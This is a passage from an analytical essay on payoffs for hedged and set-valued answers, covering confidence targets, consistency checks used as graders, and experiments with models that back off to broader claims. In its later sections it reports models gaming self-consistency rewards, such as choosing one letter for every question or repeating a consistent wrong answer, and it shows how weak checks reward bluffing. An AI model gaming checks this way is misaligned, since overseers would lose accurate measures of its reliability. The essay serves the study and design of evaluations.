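Machine learning researchers had to solve a similar problem for classifiers, programs that assign each case to one of several classes. A medical classifier may return two possible diseases instead of one. Discounted accuracy is a simple way to score such answers. It gives a true answer that leaves c possibilities open a score of 1/c, and a false answer a score of 0.

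*Utility-Based Accuracy Measures to Empirically Evaluate Credal Classifiers* (Zaffalon, Corani and Mauá, 2011) derives this payoff by treating classifiers as gamblers. The house accepts bets only on single classes and pays 1 for a winning bet. A classifier that has narrowed the possibilities to three can bet on one of them at random. If the right class is among the three, the classifier wins a third of the time. If the house and the classifier are both risk-neutral, they will therefore accept a guaranteed payment of 1/3 instead.

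Zaffalon and colleagues then point out a drawback of discounted accuracy, which is that it can give the same average score to a physician who always lists every possible disease and one who always names a disease at random. If there are two diseases, both average 0.5. But the first physician is open about not knowing which disease it is and scores exactly 0.5 each time, while the second scores 1 or 0. Someone who dislikes risk will prefer the certain 0.5. This is a reason to score a true answer above 1/c when it leaves several possibilities open, and how far above depends on how strongly the person dislikes risk. *Evaluating credal classifiers by utility-discounted predictive accuracy* (Zaffalon, Corani and Mauá, 2012) develops this approach and tests it more extensively.

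Two common versions are u65 and u80, which pay 0.65 and 0.80 for a true answer that leaves two possibilities open. Their formulas are

u65 = 1.6/c − 0.6/c²

u80 = 2.2/c − 1.2/c².

(*Credal Classification based on AODE and compression coefficients* (2012) explains both payoffs but swaps their formulas in a footnote.) A false answer still scores 0.

Mortier, Wydmuch and colleagues (2019), in *Efficient Set-Valued Prediction in Multi-Class Classification*, give a further reason to score a true list of c classes above 1/c. Suppose a classifier has to choose among a hundred classes, and ten of them have a probability of 0.1 each. A list of all ten is certain to contain the right class, but its discounted accuracy is only 0.1, the same as the expected score for naming one of the ten. Under discounted accuracy, no list has a higher expected score than the single most probable class. If a true list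 scores below 1/c, a list of that length can never be best.

### The treaty example under each payoff

The treaty question has fifteen possible answers, but we need to compare only four, the most probable answer of each length. Mortier and colleagues prove that when a false answer earns 0 and the payoff for a true one depends only on its length, the best answer must be the most probable one of its length. The same is true of Hempel's and Levi's payoffs if every city has equal content. The table gives the expected payoff of each of the four answers. The payoffs use different scales, so only figures in the same row can be compared.

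| Payoff | Paris | Paris or Vienna | Paris, Vienna or Geneva | Any of the four | Best answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy alone | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.95 | 1.00 | Any of the four |
| Hempel | 0 | 0.30 | 0.225 | 0 | Two cities |
| Levi, q = 0.1 | 0.475 | 0.75 | 0.875 | 0.90 | Any of the four |
| Levi, q = 0.5 | 0.375 | 0.55 | 0.575 | 0.50 | Three cities |
| Levi, q = 1 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0 | Two cities |
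| Dorst and Mandelkern, J = 1.5 | 0.68 | 0.98 | 1.05 | 1.00 | Three cities |
| Dorst and Mandelkern, J = 5 | 1.67 | 1.79 | 1.42 | 1.00 | Two cities |
| Dorst and Mandelkern, J = 10 | 2.81 | 2.53 | 1.69 | 1.00 | Paris |
| Discounted accuracy | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.32 | 0.25 | Paris |
| u65 | 0.50 | 0.52 | 0.44 | 0.36 | Two cities |
| u80 | 0.50 | 0.64 | 0.57 | 0.48 | Two cities |

If only accuracy counts, the empty answer scores best, as it did for the date of Darwin's book. Levi's payoff again never makes "Paris" alone the best answer. So a developer who wants a model to name a single city when it is only half sure can't use Levi's payoff with equal content for each city. With Dorst and Mandelkern's payoff, any of the four answers can be best, depending on J. The best answer changes at J = 1.23, 1.99 and 6.55, as before.

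Discounted accuracy gives the same ranking as Skipper's rule at its neutral point, J = e. Skipper's value for a true guess is then 4/c, four times the discounted accuracy. Anyone who uses discounted accuracy is therefore adopting a theory of good guessing with one particular attitude to risk.

Under u65, "Paris or Vienna" narrowly beats "Paris". It wins only if a true answer with two cities is worth more than 0.50/0.80 = 0.625. Zaffalon and colleagues think a reasonable value lies between 0.6 and 0.8, but at 0.6 the best answer would be "Paris".

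### Penalties for hedging words

A cruder way to discourage uninformative answers is to deduct a fixed amount for each hedging word, such as "possibly", "about" or "or". For example, a true answer might score 1 point, minus 0.2 for each hedging word.

| Reply | Chance of being true | Hedging words | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| In a European city | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 |
| In Paris or Vienna | 0.80 | 1 | 0.60 |
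| In Paris | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 |

The empty reply scores highest because it contains none of the words on the list. Increasing the penalty makes the scoring worse, since at 0.4 "in Paris or Vienna" would score less than "in Paris". An honest range such as "about 1855 to 1862" also loses points for "about", while "in the nineteenth century" loses none.

Taking "or" off the list would end the penalty on "in Paris or Vienna", but the empty reply would still score highest. The model could also raise its score by omitting words that express uncertainty. If the grader treats "possibly Paris" as "Paris" and deducts 0.2, dropping "possibly" raises the score without making the answer more likely to be right. Scoring answers by the possibilities they leave open avoids both problems, because "in a European city" then scores the same as an empty answer and particular words aren't penalized.

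### Confidence targets

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) examines a different fault, which is that models guess when they should admit ignorance. Nine of the ten popular language model tests it reviews mark answers only as right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know", so a guess can gain a point but never lose one.

They propose stating a confidence target t in the instructions. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t). An answer with credence p has a positive expected score exactly when p is above t. The penalty is 1 for a target of 0.5 and 9 for a target of 0.9. (They print a penalty of 2 for a target of 0.75, but their formula gives 3.) *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026) again argues that accuracy scores reward unwarranted guessing.

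With a target of 0.75, "Paris" has an expected score of 0.50 − 0.50 × 3 = −1, so the model should say "I don't know". How to score "Paris or Vienna" is less clear. If any true answer scores 1 point, "Paris or Vienna" has an expected score of 0.80 − 0.20 × 3 = 0.20, but naming three cities raises this to 0.80 and naming all four raises it to 1. If only the exact city counts as right and the grader treats everything else as "I don't know", "Paris or Vienna" scores 0 and the model has no incentive to give this partial answer.

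Kalai and colleagues are aware of the gap. They contrast "September 30" with "Sometime in autumn" as answers to a question about a date, and they call their division of answers into right, wrong and "I don't know" a "false trichotomy". They also say a model should give the most useful response in which it is at least t confident. With t = 0.75, that would be "Paris or Vienna". But their payoffs don't reward a model for choosing that response over a less useful one.

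A payoff from Mortier and colleagues can fill this gap. If a question has K possibilities, a true answer that leaves c of them open earns

1 − α × ((c − 1)/(K − 1))^β,

and a false answer earns 0. The empty answer therefore earns 1 − α. When β is 1, each extra possibility costs the same amount. A smaller β puts more of the cost on the first extra possibility, and a larger β puts more of it on the later ones.

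We can connect this payoff to confidence targets by rescaling. If we add t/(1 − t) to each of Kalai and colleagues' payoffs and multiply by 1 − t, a right answer earns 1, "I don't know" earns t and a wrong answer earns 0. Answers keep the same ranking by expected score. Setting α to 1 − t in Mortier and colleagues' formula gives the same three payoffs, plus intermediate ones for partial answers. With β = 1, the treaty example gives these expected scores.

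| Answer | t = 0.5 | t = 0.75 | t = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Paris or Vienna | 0.67 | 0.73 | 0.77 |
| Paris, Vienna or Geneva | 0.63 | 0.79 | 0.89 |
| Any of the four, or "I don't know" | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.90 |

The best answer leaves two cities open at a target of 0.5, three at 0.75 and all four at 0.9. The target is no longer a simple threshold, since "Paris or Vienna" has a credence of 0.80 but isn't the best answer at 0.75. The target now sets the payoff for admitting complete ignorance, and β determines how quickly the payoff falls towards that value as the answer leaves more cities open.

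### Setting the exchange rate from users' stakes

The right payoff depends on what people will do with the answer. Suppose a historian wants to find the signed original of the treaty, which is in an archive in the city where the delegates signed it. Finding it is worth 10 to her. She visits the cities that the model lists, in random order, until she finds the document or has visited them all. The table gives the expected value of each answer when each trip costs her 2 and when it costs her 4.

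| Answer | Each trip costs 2 | Each trip costs 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Paris | 3.0 | 1.0 |
| Paris or Vienna | 4.8 | 1.6 |
| Paris, Vienna or Geneva | 5.4 | 1.3 |
| Any of the four | 5.0 | 0 |

The best answer names three cities when trips are cheap and two when they are expensive. A longer false answer costs her more than a shorter one because she makes more wasted trips. Levi's payoff also penalizes longer false answers more, while Hempel's penalizes shorter ones more. The other payoffs in the treaty table give all false answers the same value.

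Developers seldom know their users' costs in this much detail. A simpler method is to ask users to suppose that the city is either Paris or Vienna, and to say how sure of Paris the model should be before it answers with Paris alone. If a false answer earns 0 and a true one-city answer earns 1, a true two-city answer should earn the probability the user gives, so 0.65 for a user who says 65%. In the treaty example, the probability of Paris, given that the city is Paris or Vienna, is 0.50/0.80 = 62.5%, so the model should name both cities for this user but only Paris for a user who says 60%.

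No single payoff will suit all users. Kalai and colleagues say the ideal penalty might reflect real harms, but working this out for every problem, application and group of users is impractical. They prefer to state the penalty in the instructions, even if the figure is somewhat arbitrary, so that a model can adapt to it. A developer could state the payoff for partial answers in the same way, for example 1 point for one city and 0.65 for two. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) describes a way to train models to adapt to stated targets. *A Unified Evaluation Framework for Epistemic Predictions* (Manchingal, Mubashar and colleagues, 2025) also lets users choose the balance between accuracy and precision when evaluating classifiers.

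A user's stakes can differ from the developer's. Zaffalon and colleagues contrast a patient, who cares about one diagnosis, with an online trader, who cares about the total from a day's trades. Over many trials, the physician who lists every disease and the one who guesses at random get nearly the same total, so there is less reason to give extra credit for caution. A developer who looks only at average scores is in a similar position to the trader. But most users are more like the patient, which is a reason to base the score on users' attitude to risk.

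Payoffs are harder to set when some errors are worse than others. Leaving cancer off a list of possible diagnoses, for example, is usually worse than leaving off a cold. A developer could assign a separate payoff to every combination of answer and truth, but even the treaty question would need 15 × 4 = 60 payoffs, and a question with ten possibilities would need 10,230. *Compact set-valued deep ensembling in multi-class classification* (2026) reports that no known general payoff for unequal errors has the desirable properties of the simpler ones and also lets a program find the best answer efficiently.

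### Scoring without the model's credences

The tables above use credences to work out which answer a model should give, but a developer can score the answer it actually gives knowing only the truth and the number of possibilities the answer leaves open. Under u65, "Paris or Vienna" scores 0.65 if the delegates signed in either city and 0 if they didn't. Suppose a model answers 100 questions like this one, and its credences match how often each answer is right. It will score about 50 points by always naming the most probable answer and about 52 by always naming the two most probable. The better policy scores higher without the developer having to ask the model how confident it is.

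This works only if the measure of content doesn't depend on the model's credences. If a developer used cont, which is 1 minus an answer's probability, the model would have to report that probability, and it could make its answer look more informative by reporting a lower one. Counting cities avoids this problem, as does Levi's M, which the developer can choose without knowing anything about the model.

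The model needs some internal guide to how likely it is to be right, and it has to use that guide when deciding what to say. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) gives evidence that Gemma 27B does this. The model declined to answer more often when its measured confidence was lower or when the instructions set a higher confidence threshold for answering. An overconfident model will still choose badly. If it has a credence of 0.70 in Paris and 0.10 in Vienna when the correct figures are 0.50 and 0.30, it will answer "Paris" under u65 and earn 0.50 on average, instead of the 0.52 it would earn by answering "Paris or Vienna".

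A gap of 0.02 is hard to detect because luck has a large effect on the score for any one question. "Paris" scores 0.35 more than "Paris or Vienna" if the delegates signed in Paris and 0.65 less if they signed in Vienna. A developer would need nearly 1,900 questions like this one before the average gap was twice its standard error, a common minimum for ruling out chance. Under u80 the gap is 0.14, so about 40 questions would be enough.

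## Scoring answers when only their consistency can be checked

To use any of those payoffs, a developer has to know the true answer. For a forecast or an unsolved crime, the developer may only be able to check consistency, such as by comparing the model's answers to several paraphrases of the question. An answer that passes the check then earns what a true answer would have earned.

Suppose the check fails a false answer with chance d, its detection rate, and wrongly fails a true answer with chance f, its false-alarm rate. If Q is the chance that an answer is true, its chance of passing is

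Q(1 − f) + (1 − Q)(1 − d) = (1 − d) + Q(d − f).

*Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) uses an equivalent formula for graders that make mistakes. When d is greater than f, answers that are more likely to be true are more likely to pass. A model rewarded only for passing should therefore give the empty answer, as it should when only truth counts. With d = 0.5 and f = 0, "Paris" passes 75% of the time, "Paris or Vienna" 90% of the time, and an answer naming all four cities always passes.

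### Why an imperfect check makes a model bolder

The derivation below is an original extension of Levi's rule, which gives an answer a score of Q − qM. Here q is boldness and M is the share of the cities that the answer leaves open. The derivation makes four assumptions:

- d and f are the same for every answer.
- The model has accurate credences and gives the answer with the highest expected reward.
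- The developer rewards content whether or not the answer passes, just as Levi values it whether or not the answer is true.
- Contradictions are not allowed.

Replacing the chance of being true with the chance of passing gives

(1 − d) + Q(d − f) − qM.

The term 1 − d is the same for every answer, so it doesn't affect their ranking. If d is greater than f, we can divide the rest by d − f, which leaves

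Q − [q/(d − f)]M.

This is Levi's formula with q replaced by q/(d − f), which we can call the model's effective boldness. Effective boldness is higher than q unless the check is perfect. The table gives the expected rewards in the treaty example for q = 0.5 and f = 0.

| Detection rate | Effective boldness | Paris | Paris or Vienna | Paris, Vienna or Geneva | Any of the four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
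| 1.0 | 0.50 | 0.375 | 0.550 | 0.575 | 0.500 |
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.625 | 0.650 | 0.600 | 0.500 |
| 0.4 | 1.25 | 0.675 | 0.670 | 0.605 | 0.500 |

The best answer names three cities when the check is perfect, two when d is 0.5, and only Paris when d is 0.4. Lowering d shrinks the reward for being right but not the reward for content. When d is 0.4, an extra 0.10 of credence adds only 0.04 to the expected reward.

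Levi limits boldness to 1, but an imperfect check can raise effective boldness above 1. Suppose d is 0.4 and the model has no evidence favoring any of the four cities, so its credence in each is 0.25. Naming all four scores 0.50, while naming one at random scores 0.6 + 0.25 × 0.4 − 0.125 = 0.575. The model therefore scores best by bluffing, as it does whenever q is greater than d − f.

Rewarding content only when an answer passes the check doesn't remove the problem. Under Dorst and Mandelkern's payoff with J = 5, "Berlin" has an expected value of 0.17 when the truth is known. If a check with d = 0.4 and f = 0 replaces the truth, "Berlin" passes 62% of the time and its expected value rises to 2.07, about twice that of the empty answer. The best answer changes from "Paris or Vienna" to "Paris".

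Rad and colleagues are more optimistic about graders that reward only correctness. In their model, training improves accuracy if d − f is above zero, and the grader's mistakes only slow the improvement. If d − f is below zero, training reduces accuracy. But when content earns a separate reward, the grader's mistakes also change which answer earns the most reward.

### How well consistency separates true answers from false ones

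In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, Ding (2026) analysed data from 53 people who each asked models the same questions 50 times. One question set was GPQA Diamond, a graduate-level science test with four options per question. If an answer passes when at least 80% of the samples agree on it, we can estimate d and f from the published averages.

| Model | d | f | d − f | Effective boldness if q = 0.5 |
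|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini, first group | 0.54 | 0.24 | 0.30 | 1.7 |
| GPT-4.1, first group | 0.29 | 0.17 | 0.12 | 4.1 |
| GPT-4.1 mini, second group | 0.52 | 0.31 | 0.21 | 2.4 |
| GPT-4.1 mini reasoning step by step, second group | 0.61 | 0.27 | 0.34 | 1.5 |

In every row, a content reward of q = 0.5 would make bluffing the best policy for a model with no information about the answers. To get an effective boldness of 0.5, the developer would have to reduce q to between 0.06 and 0.17. The larger GPT-4.1 has the lowest detection rate because it repeats its answers more often than the mini model but is no more accurate on these questions.

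Results also depend on the subject. *Is This Your Final Answer?* (Wu, Jiang and Aragam, 2026) tested 16 models on six benchmarks. It measured each check by its AUROC, the chance that the check ranks a random true answer above a random false one, with ties counting half. Agreement between repeated samples had an average AUROC of 0.86 on simple arithmetic problems, 0.79 on short factual questions and 0.58 on high school statistics. Comparing paraphrases did slightly worse on all three. Adding an irrelevant sentence before the question did better, with 0.92, 0.82 and 0.60. A pass-or-fail check has an AUROC of (1 + d − f)/2, so 0.82 corresponds to a d − f of 0.64, and 0.60 to 0.20.

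Consistency checks miss errors that a model makes every time. *Too Consistent to Detect* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) looked for wrong answers that stayed the same across 15 further samples. Larger models made far fewer errors that varied between samples, but about as many stable ones, or slightly more. The checks can therefore catch a smaller share of a better model's errors, because a larger share of them are stable. In an extreme case reported by *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026), leading models repeated their few errors on a law school admission test in all five samples, so comparing the samples would have caught none of them.

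Taking more samples doesn't solve the problem of consistent wrong answers. *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) found that, in Ding's GPQA data, models' stable preferences for particular wrong answers could account for 81% to 93% of the agreement when the majority was wrong. Reordering the options doesn't catch every error either. *Understanding Jev-Style System One Models* (2026) found that each of twelve models gave the same wrong answer in every order on 12% to 27% of questions.

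Asking a different model may help more. Tan and colleagues report that when Qwen2.5-14B made a stable error, Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error only 9.6% of the time. But Zhang and colleagues cite a study of more than 350 models in which pairs of models gave the same answer 60% of the time when both were wrong.

Defenders of consistency can point out that a model has already learned a lot from its training data. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) argues that most coherent falsehoods therefore score worse than the truth, because they conflict with the data. This is a good reason to expect d to be above f on well-documented subjects. It is less convincing where the data repeat a misconception or contain little about the subject.

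People can be consistently wrong too. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) describes a task in which people judged the gender of bloggers from their writing. Their labels were perfectly consistent but only 60% accurate on the test set. A consistency check would have passed every label, so d and f would both have been zero, and only content would have affected the ranking of answers.

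Consistency may be more useful for choosing between forecasters than for choosing between one forecaster's answers. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024) found that forecasters that did better on certain consistency checks also tended to have better Brier scores. This correlation doesn't show which of a forecaster's answers are right.

### When detection and false alarms depend on the answer

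In the derivation, d and f were the same for every answer. In practice, false answers are probably harder to catch when they are less specific. "Paris" and "Vienna" contradict each other, but "Paris or Vienna" and "Vienna or Geneva" can both be true, so a check for contradictions will pass them even if the delegates signed in Berlin. This favors less specific answers. If d is 0.4 for "Paris" but 0.3 for "Paris or Vienna", the expected rewards are 0.675 and 0.69, so the model should name both cities instead of only Paris.

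A checker may also not know whether two vague answers conflict. *Decide less, communicate more* (2025) describes medical fact-checkers who disagreed about the claim that herbs help with "regulating the cycle". Some took it to mean easing menstrual symptoms, and others took it to mean skipping menstruation. Automated checkers may not try to test such claims. *RAVE* (2025) reports that most of the checkable claims its detector missed in one dataset were broad generalizations without details such as dates or names. Crediting a vague answer only for what every reasonable reading rules out reduces the incentive to give one, but doesn't make vague answers easier to detect.

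True answers can also fail a check. *Same Question, Different Answers* (Faghih, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reworded questions without changing their meaning and found that models often got the reworded versions wrong after answering the originals correctly. For some models, up to 47% of the sets of rewordings produced conflicting results. Checks that use negation may cause more false alarms, since *How Language Models Process Negation* (2026) found that models were much less accurate on negated prompts than on plain ones. A model can correctly say that the delegates signed in Paris and still answer wrongly when asked where they did not sign.

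The effect of false alarms depends on which answers they affect. Suppose d is 0.5 and q is 0.5, so that without false alarms the best answer is "Paris or Vienna". If f is 0.1 for every answer, effective boldness rises to 0.5/0.4 = 1.25 and the best answer becomes "Paris". If f is 0.1 only for answers that name a single city, "Paris or Vienna" remains the best answer, because it still earns 0.65 while "Paris" earns 0.575.

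Consistency checks probably reject correct answers more often when the answers are specific. *Teaching Language Models to Adapt Answer Granularity to Their Confidence* (Ellinger and Groh, 2026) gives an example in which sampled answers disagree about the day and month of Einstein's birth but all give the year as 1879. A correct full date would fail a check for agreement between those samples, while "1879" would pass.

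Stable false beliefs, by contrast, lower d, which raises effective boldness and favours specific answers. If half of a model's errors are stable and the check catches 80% of the rest, d is only 0.4 overall. When the model's belief is both stable and false, the check will pass the specific wrong answer every time. *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (2025) found that models can be very certain of a wrong answer even when they have the knowledge to give the right one.

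### Measuring the check before setting the reward

A developer should therefore measure d and f on questions with known answers before deciding how much to reward content. This involves sorting a model's answers by specificity, marking each one true or false, and running the consistency check. At each level of specificity, d is the share of false answers that fail the check, and f is the share of true answers that fail it.

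If d − f is about the same at every level, the developer can set q by multiplying d − f by the effective boldness they want the model to have. For example, if d = 0.4, f = 0 and the desired effective boldness is 0.5, q should be 0.2.

If the rates differ between levels, the developer can adjust the rewards and penalties at each level. Suppose an answer earns d/(d − f) for passing and loses (1 − d)/(d − f) for failing. A true answer then earns 1 on average and a false one earns 0, as they would if the developer knew the truth. With d = 0.4 and f = 0, an answer earns 1 for passing and loses 1.5 for failing. Adding the usual content term with q = 0.5 makes three cities the best answer again. But if d − f is small, the rewards and penalties become very large. With the figures for GPT-4.1, an answer would earn about 2.4 for passing and lose about 6 for failing, so luck would have a large effect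 on each score.

Small values of d − f are also hard to measure. With 100 true and 100 false answers and GPT-4.1's rates, the 95% interval for d − f runs from about 0 to 0.24. Effective boldness at q = 0.5 could then be anything above about 2. With 1,000 of each, the interval narrows to between 0.08 and 0.16. *MedPhysBench* (2026), a test of how well models find errors in medical physics calculations, reports intervals for the detection rate, the false-alarm rate and the difference between them.

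The test questions should be as hard as the ones the check will be used on. In a small experiment, *The Detection-Extraction Gap* (2026) found high agreement on 2 of 17 wrong answers to mathematics problems, but on 4 of 10 wrong answers to GPQA questions. A developer who measured d on easy questions could therefore overestimate it, set the content reward too high and encourage bluffing on hard questions.

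An average over all subjects can hide similar differences. Ellinger and Groh taught models to give an answer only when enough of 20 samples agreed, and compared different thresholds for agreement. Their score rewards correct answers for being specific and penalizes errors. For Ministral 3 3B, raising the threshold from 70% to 100% improved the score for dates from 39 to 49 but lowered the score for places from 39 to 21. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) reports that an automatic code checker's mistakes were concentrated on certain tasks, which its average error rate didn't reveal.

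Developers also need to repeat the measurements during training, because a model can learn to pass the check without becoming more accurate. In *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?* (2026), a small model rewarded for agreeing with itself mostly settled on the same letter for all 64 multiple-choice questions. *Co-rewarding* (2025) describes models that learned to put a wrong but consistent answer in the final-answer box. A content reward doesn't discourage this, since a single letter is a complete answer and receives the full reward. Developers can detect the problem if they keep testing the model on questions with known answers, where d will fall as the model learns to repeat its errors.

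## Experiments with models that adjust how specific they are

Several research groups have built models that back off, or give a broader answer when they are unsure of a specific one. By checking the answers against a reference such as Wikipedia, the researchers can measure how many errors this prevents and how much detail it loses.

### From image labels to questions about people

Backing off, or giving a broader answer when uncertain, began with programs that name the object in a photograph. In *Hedging Your Bets* (2012), Deng, Krause and colleagues arranged the possible labels in a hierarchy so that the program could give a broader one when it was uncertain. The program is designed to give as much information as possible while keeping its error rate below a chosen limit. We can treat this as a payoff in which a correct label earns a fixed amount plus its information, and a wrong label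 earns 0 however specific it is. In his thesis, Deng (2012) reports 90% accuracy on 10,000 classes, with informative answers 83% of the time. *Level Selector Network for Optimizing Accuracy Specificity Trade Offs* (Iqbal, 2019) gives "entity" as the answer that carries no information in this task. *Hierarchical Selective Classification* (2024) continues this work with programs that back off from, say, "golden retriever" to "dog".

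Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024) studied this tradeoff in language models in *Narrowing the Knowledge Evaluation Gap*. They collected questions with correct answers at several levels of specificity. Asked who wrote *The Golden Gate*, for example, a model could correctly answer "Alistair MacLean", "a Scottish novelist" or "a novelist". They found that models tend to be too specific, and proposed sampling several answers and merging them into the most specific answer consistent with them all. If the samples are Hamburg, Bonn and Berlin, the merged answer is Germany. Their score gives less credit for broader correct answers and none for errors or abstentions.

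### Backing off one claim at a time

A model may be confident in some claims in a long answer and unsure of others. Goren, Galil and El-Yaniv (2026), in *When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?*, describe Selective Abstraction, a method that treats each claim separately. The model writes an answer, splits it into short claims and gives each one a confidence score from 0 to 100. If a claim scores below a chosen threshold, the model writes a series of broader versions, such as "March 1920", "1920" and "the 1920s" for an exact date. It keeps the most specific version that scores above the threshold, or drops the claim if none does, and then joins the remaining claims into a new text.

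They measured a claim's information by how many things it could be true of. The public database Wikidata lists 12,352,844 people, including 20,313 born in London, so "was born in London" scores

1 − log 20,313 ÷ log 12,352,844 = 0.39.

"Was born in England" scores 0.28 and "is a person" scores 0. The score is Carnap and Bar-Hillel's information measure, inf, calculated with every person equally probable and rescaled so that a claim true of only one person scores 1.

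Goren and colleagues tested five models, from GPT-5.2 to the small Qwen3-4B, on 183 requests for biographies and 76 questions from LongFact, a test of long factual answers. An AI fact-checker searched Wikipedia for support for each claim. The researchers averaged the share of unsupported claims over different amounts of retained information. Backing off lowered this average by 21% for the biographies and 13% for LongFact compared with deleting uncertain claims. It lowered the average by 7% and 8%, respectively, compared with rewriting each uncertain claim once instead of producing a series of versions. For the same amount of information, five other methods, including merging sampled answers, had a share of unsupported claims that was on average 4 to 26 percentage points higher than with backing off.

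In *Answer Only as Precisely as Justified*, Huang, Xu and colleagues (2026) describe a method that keeps each claim, replaces it with a single broader version or leaves it out. A supported claim scores 1 if it is specific and 0.6 if it is general. An omission scores 0, and an unsupported claim scores −1 at either level. A program estimates how well the evidence supports each version and compares the estimates with two thresholds. The researchers tuned these thresholds on separate data to get the highest score while keeping unsupported claims below about 10%. They tested the method on 11,705 claims from GPT-5.4's answers to 2,280 LongFact prompts.

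| Method | Claims in the final answers | Share supported | Score per claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| No editing | 11,705 | 92.3% | 0.846 |
| Withhold whole answers | 7,365 | 98.3% | 0.607 |
| Delete claims | 10,823 | 98.8% | 0.902 |
| Back off, fixed thresholds | 10,948 | 99.3% | 0.852 |
| Back off, tuned thresholds | 11,085 | 98.7% | 0.913 |
| Back off, knowing which claims have support | 11,056 | 100% | 0.936 |

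These totals imply that the tuned method used about 260 general claims. It kept about the same number of specific claims as deletion did, so its advantage came from the general ones. The evidence supported about 245 of these and did not support the other 17 or so, for a gain of 245 × 0.6 − 17 = 130 points, or 0.011 per claim. Backing off was therefore slightly less accurate than deletion in this test, but the extra information outweighed the extra errors.

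Even a program that knew which claims had support could have replaced only about 250 of the 900 unsupported ones with a supported, more general version, because the rest had none. Making claims more general too readily can also be worse than deleting them. With fixed thresholds, the method made about 2,100 claims more general, including over 1,000 that the evidence already supported as written.

### Asking for a chosen level of accuracy

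In *Factuality on Demand*, Gong, Chen and colleagues (2026) let the user choose what share of the facts in an answer must be correct. They had the model Mistral-7B write biographies of 500 people, then deleted the facts it was least confident about until the rest met the target. They trained the model on the shortened biographies, so it learned to leave facts out but not to make them more general. The table shows how often its biographies of 183 other people met the target.

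| Target | No instruction | Instruction without training | Instruction after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% correct | 15.9% | 14.8% | 18.7% |
| 90% correct | 5.5% | 3.8% | 12.6% |
| 100% correct | 0% | 0% | 23.6% |

Training helped, but for each accuracy target, more than three quarters of the model's biographies still missed it. A user who wanted 90% accuracy would have done better to ask for 100%. At least 23.6% of the resulting biographies would have met the 90% target, compared with 12.6% when the user asked for 90%.

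Another weakness of a target for the share of correct facts is that a model can meet it by adding trivial truths. If 7 of 10 facts are correct, adding 10 facts such as "she was a person" makes 17 of 20 correct, or 85%, without removing any errors. Gong and colleagues measure informativeness by counting facts, so the padded biography would also count as more informative. In one place they count only verified facts and adjust for length, but in another they count all facts, including false ones.

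### Teaching a model to choose the level

Ellinger and Groh used agreement between samples to train models to answer at the right level of specificity without later editing. They asked when or where 1,640 well-known people were born or died. The training answer was the most specific value that at least 16 of 20 samples supported. If enough samples gave usable answers but no value had that much support, the training answer was "I don't know".

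The researchers score a correct answer by how far it narrows the possibilities, on a logarithmic scale. For dates, a century scores 0.18, a decade 0.36, a year 0.54, a month 0.73 and an exact day 1. For places, a country scores 0.51 and a city 1. Any wrong answer scores −1, and no answer scores 0. The table gives average scores multiplied by 100. For "One fixed level", the researchers took the untrained model's answers and broadened any that were more specific than a single level, such as the year, to that level. They chose the level afterwards to give the best test score.

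| Model | Dates: before | Dates: trained | Dates: one fixed level | Places: before | Places: trained | Places: one fixed level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LFM2.5-1.2B | −73.5 | 3.5 | 3.4 | −34.1 | 9.5 | −7.8 |
| Ministral 3 3B | −23.8 | 29.6 | 15.0 | −12.0 | 4.8 | −4.0 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 20.0 | 37.5 | 29.3 | −19.3 | 12.5 | −7.8 |
| Gemma 4 31B | −2.6 | 15.5 | 29.9 | 19.2 | 16.5 | 19.2 |

Training improved seven of the eight scores, but for Gemma, the largest model, shortening every date to the year worked better than training. Merging sampled answers, as Yona and colleagues proposed, clearly beat training for Ministral on places, but it requires 20 answers to each question.

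Some of the improvement came from declining to answer. The published figures imply that the share of questions about places that Ministral answered wrongly fell from 56% to 6%, but the share it answered correctly also fell, from 44% to 32%. It answered all of these questions before training and declined to answer 62% of them afterwards.

### The payoffs behind the four methods

None of the four studies penalizes a false specific claim more than a false general one.

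| Study | How it measures specificity | What determines the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Goren and colleagues | Information, from the number of things a claim fits | The most specific version above a confidence threshold |
| Gong and colleagues | Number of facts | The share of facts that must be correct |
| Huang and colleagues | Level, with 1 for specific and 0.6 for general | Two thresholds tuned to give the best score |
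| Ellinger and Groh | Level in a hierarchy, weighted by information | The most specific value in at least 16 of 20 samples |

If we add 1 to each of Huang and colleagues' payoffs and divide by 2, a specific truth earns 1, a general truth 0.8, an omission 0.5 and an error 0. A general truth then earns the same as a true two-possibility answer under u80, and an omission earns the same as "I don't know" with a confidence target of 0.5. To maximize its expected score, a model should keep a detail only if the probability that the detail is correct, given that the general claim is true, is above 0.8.

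When all errors carry the same penalty, a general claim needs a higher credence than a specific one to be worth making, because it scores less if true. Under Ellinger and Groh's score, answering is better than not answering when the credence is above 0.50 for a day, 0.65 for a year and 0.85 for a century. But their training rule requires 80% agreement at every level. Answering with a century at a credence of 0.80 has an expected score of 0.80 × 0.18 − 0.20 = −0.056, which is worse than the score of 0 for not answering.

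### Changing the score

In Huang and colleagues' test, the advantage of backing off over deletion depends more on the penalty for errors than on the value of 0.6 for a general truth. With the same edited answers, backing off would still score higher if a general truth were worth anything above about 0.07. But if an unsupported claim lost 9 points instead of 1, the extra errors from backing off would roughly cancel the extra information.

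When Ellinger and Groh removed the penalty for errors, training improved only three of the eight scores. Their main result therefore holds only for users who would rather have no answer than a wrong one.

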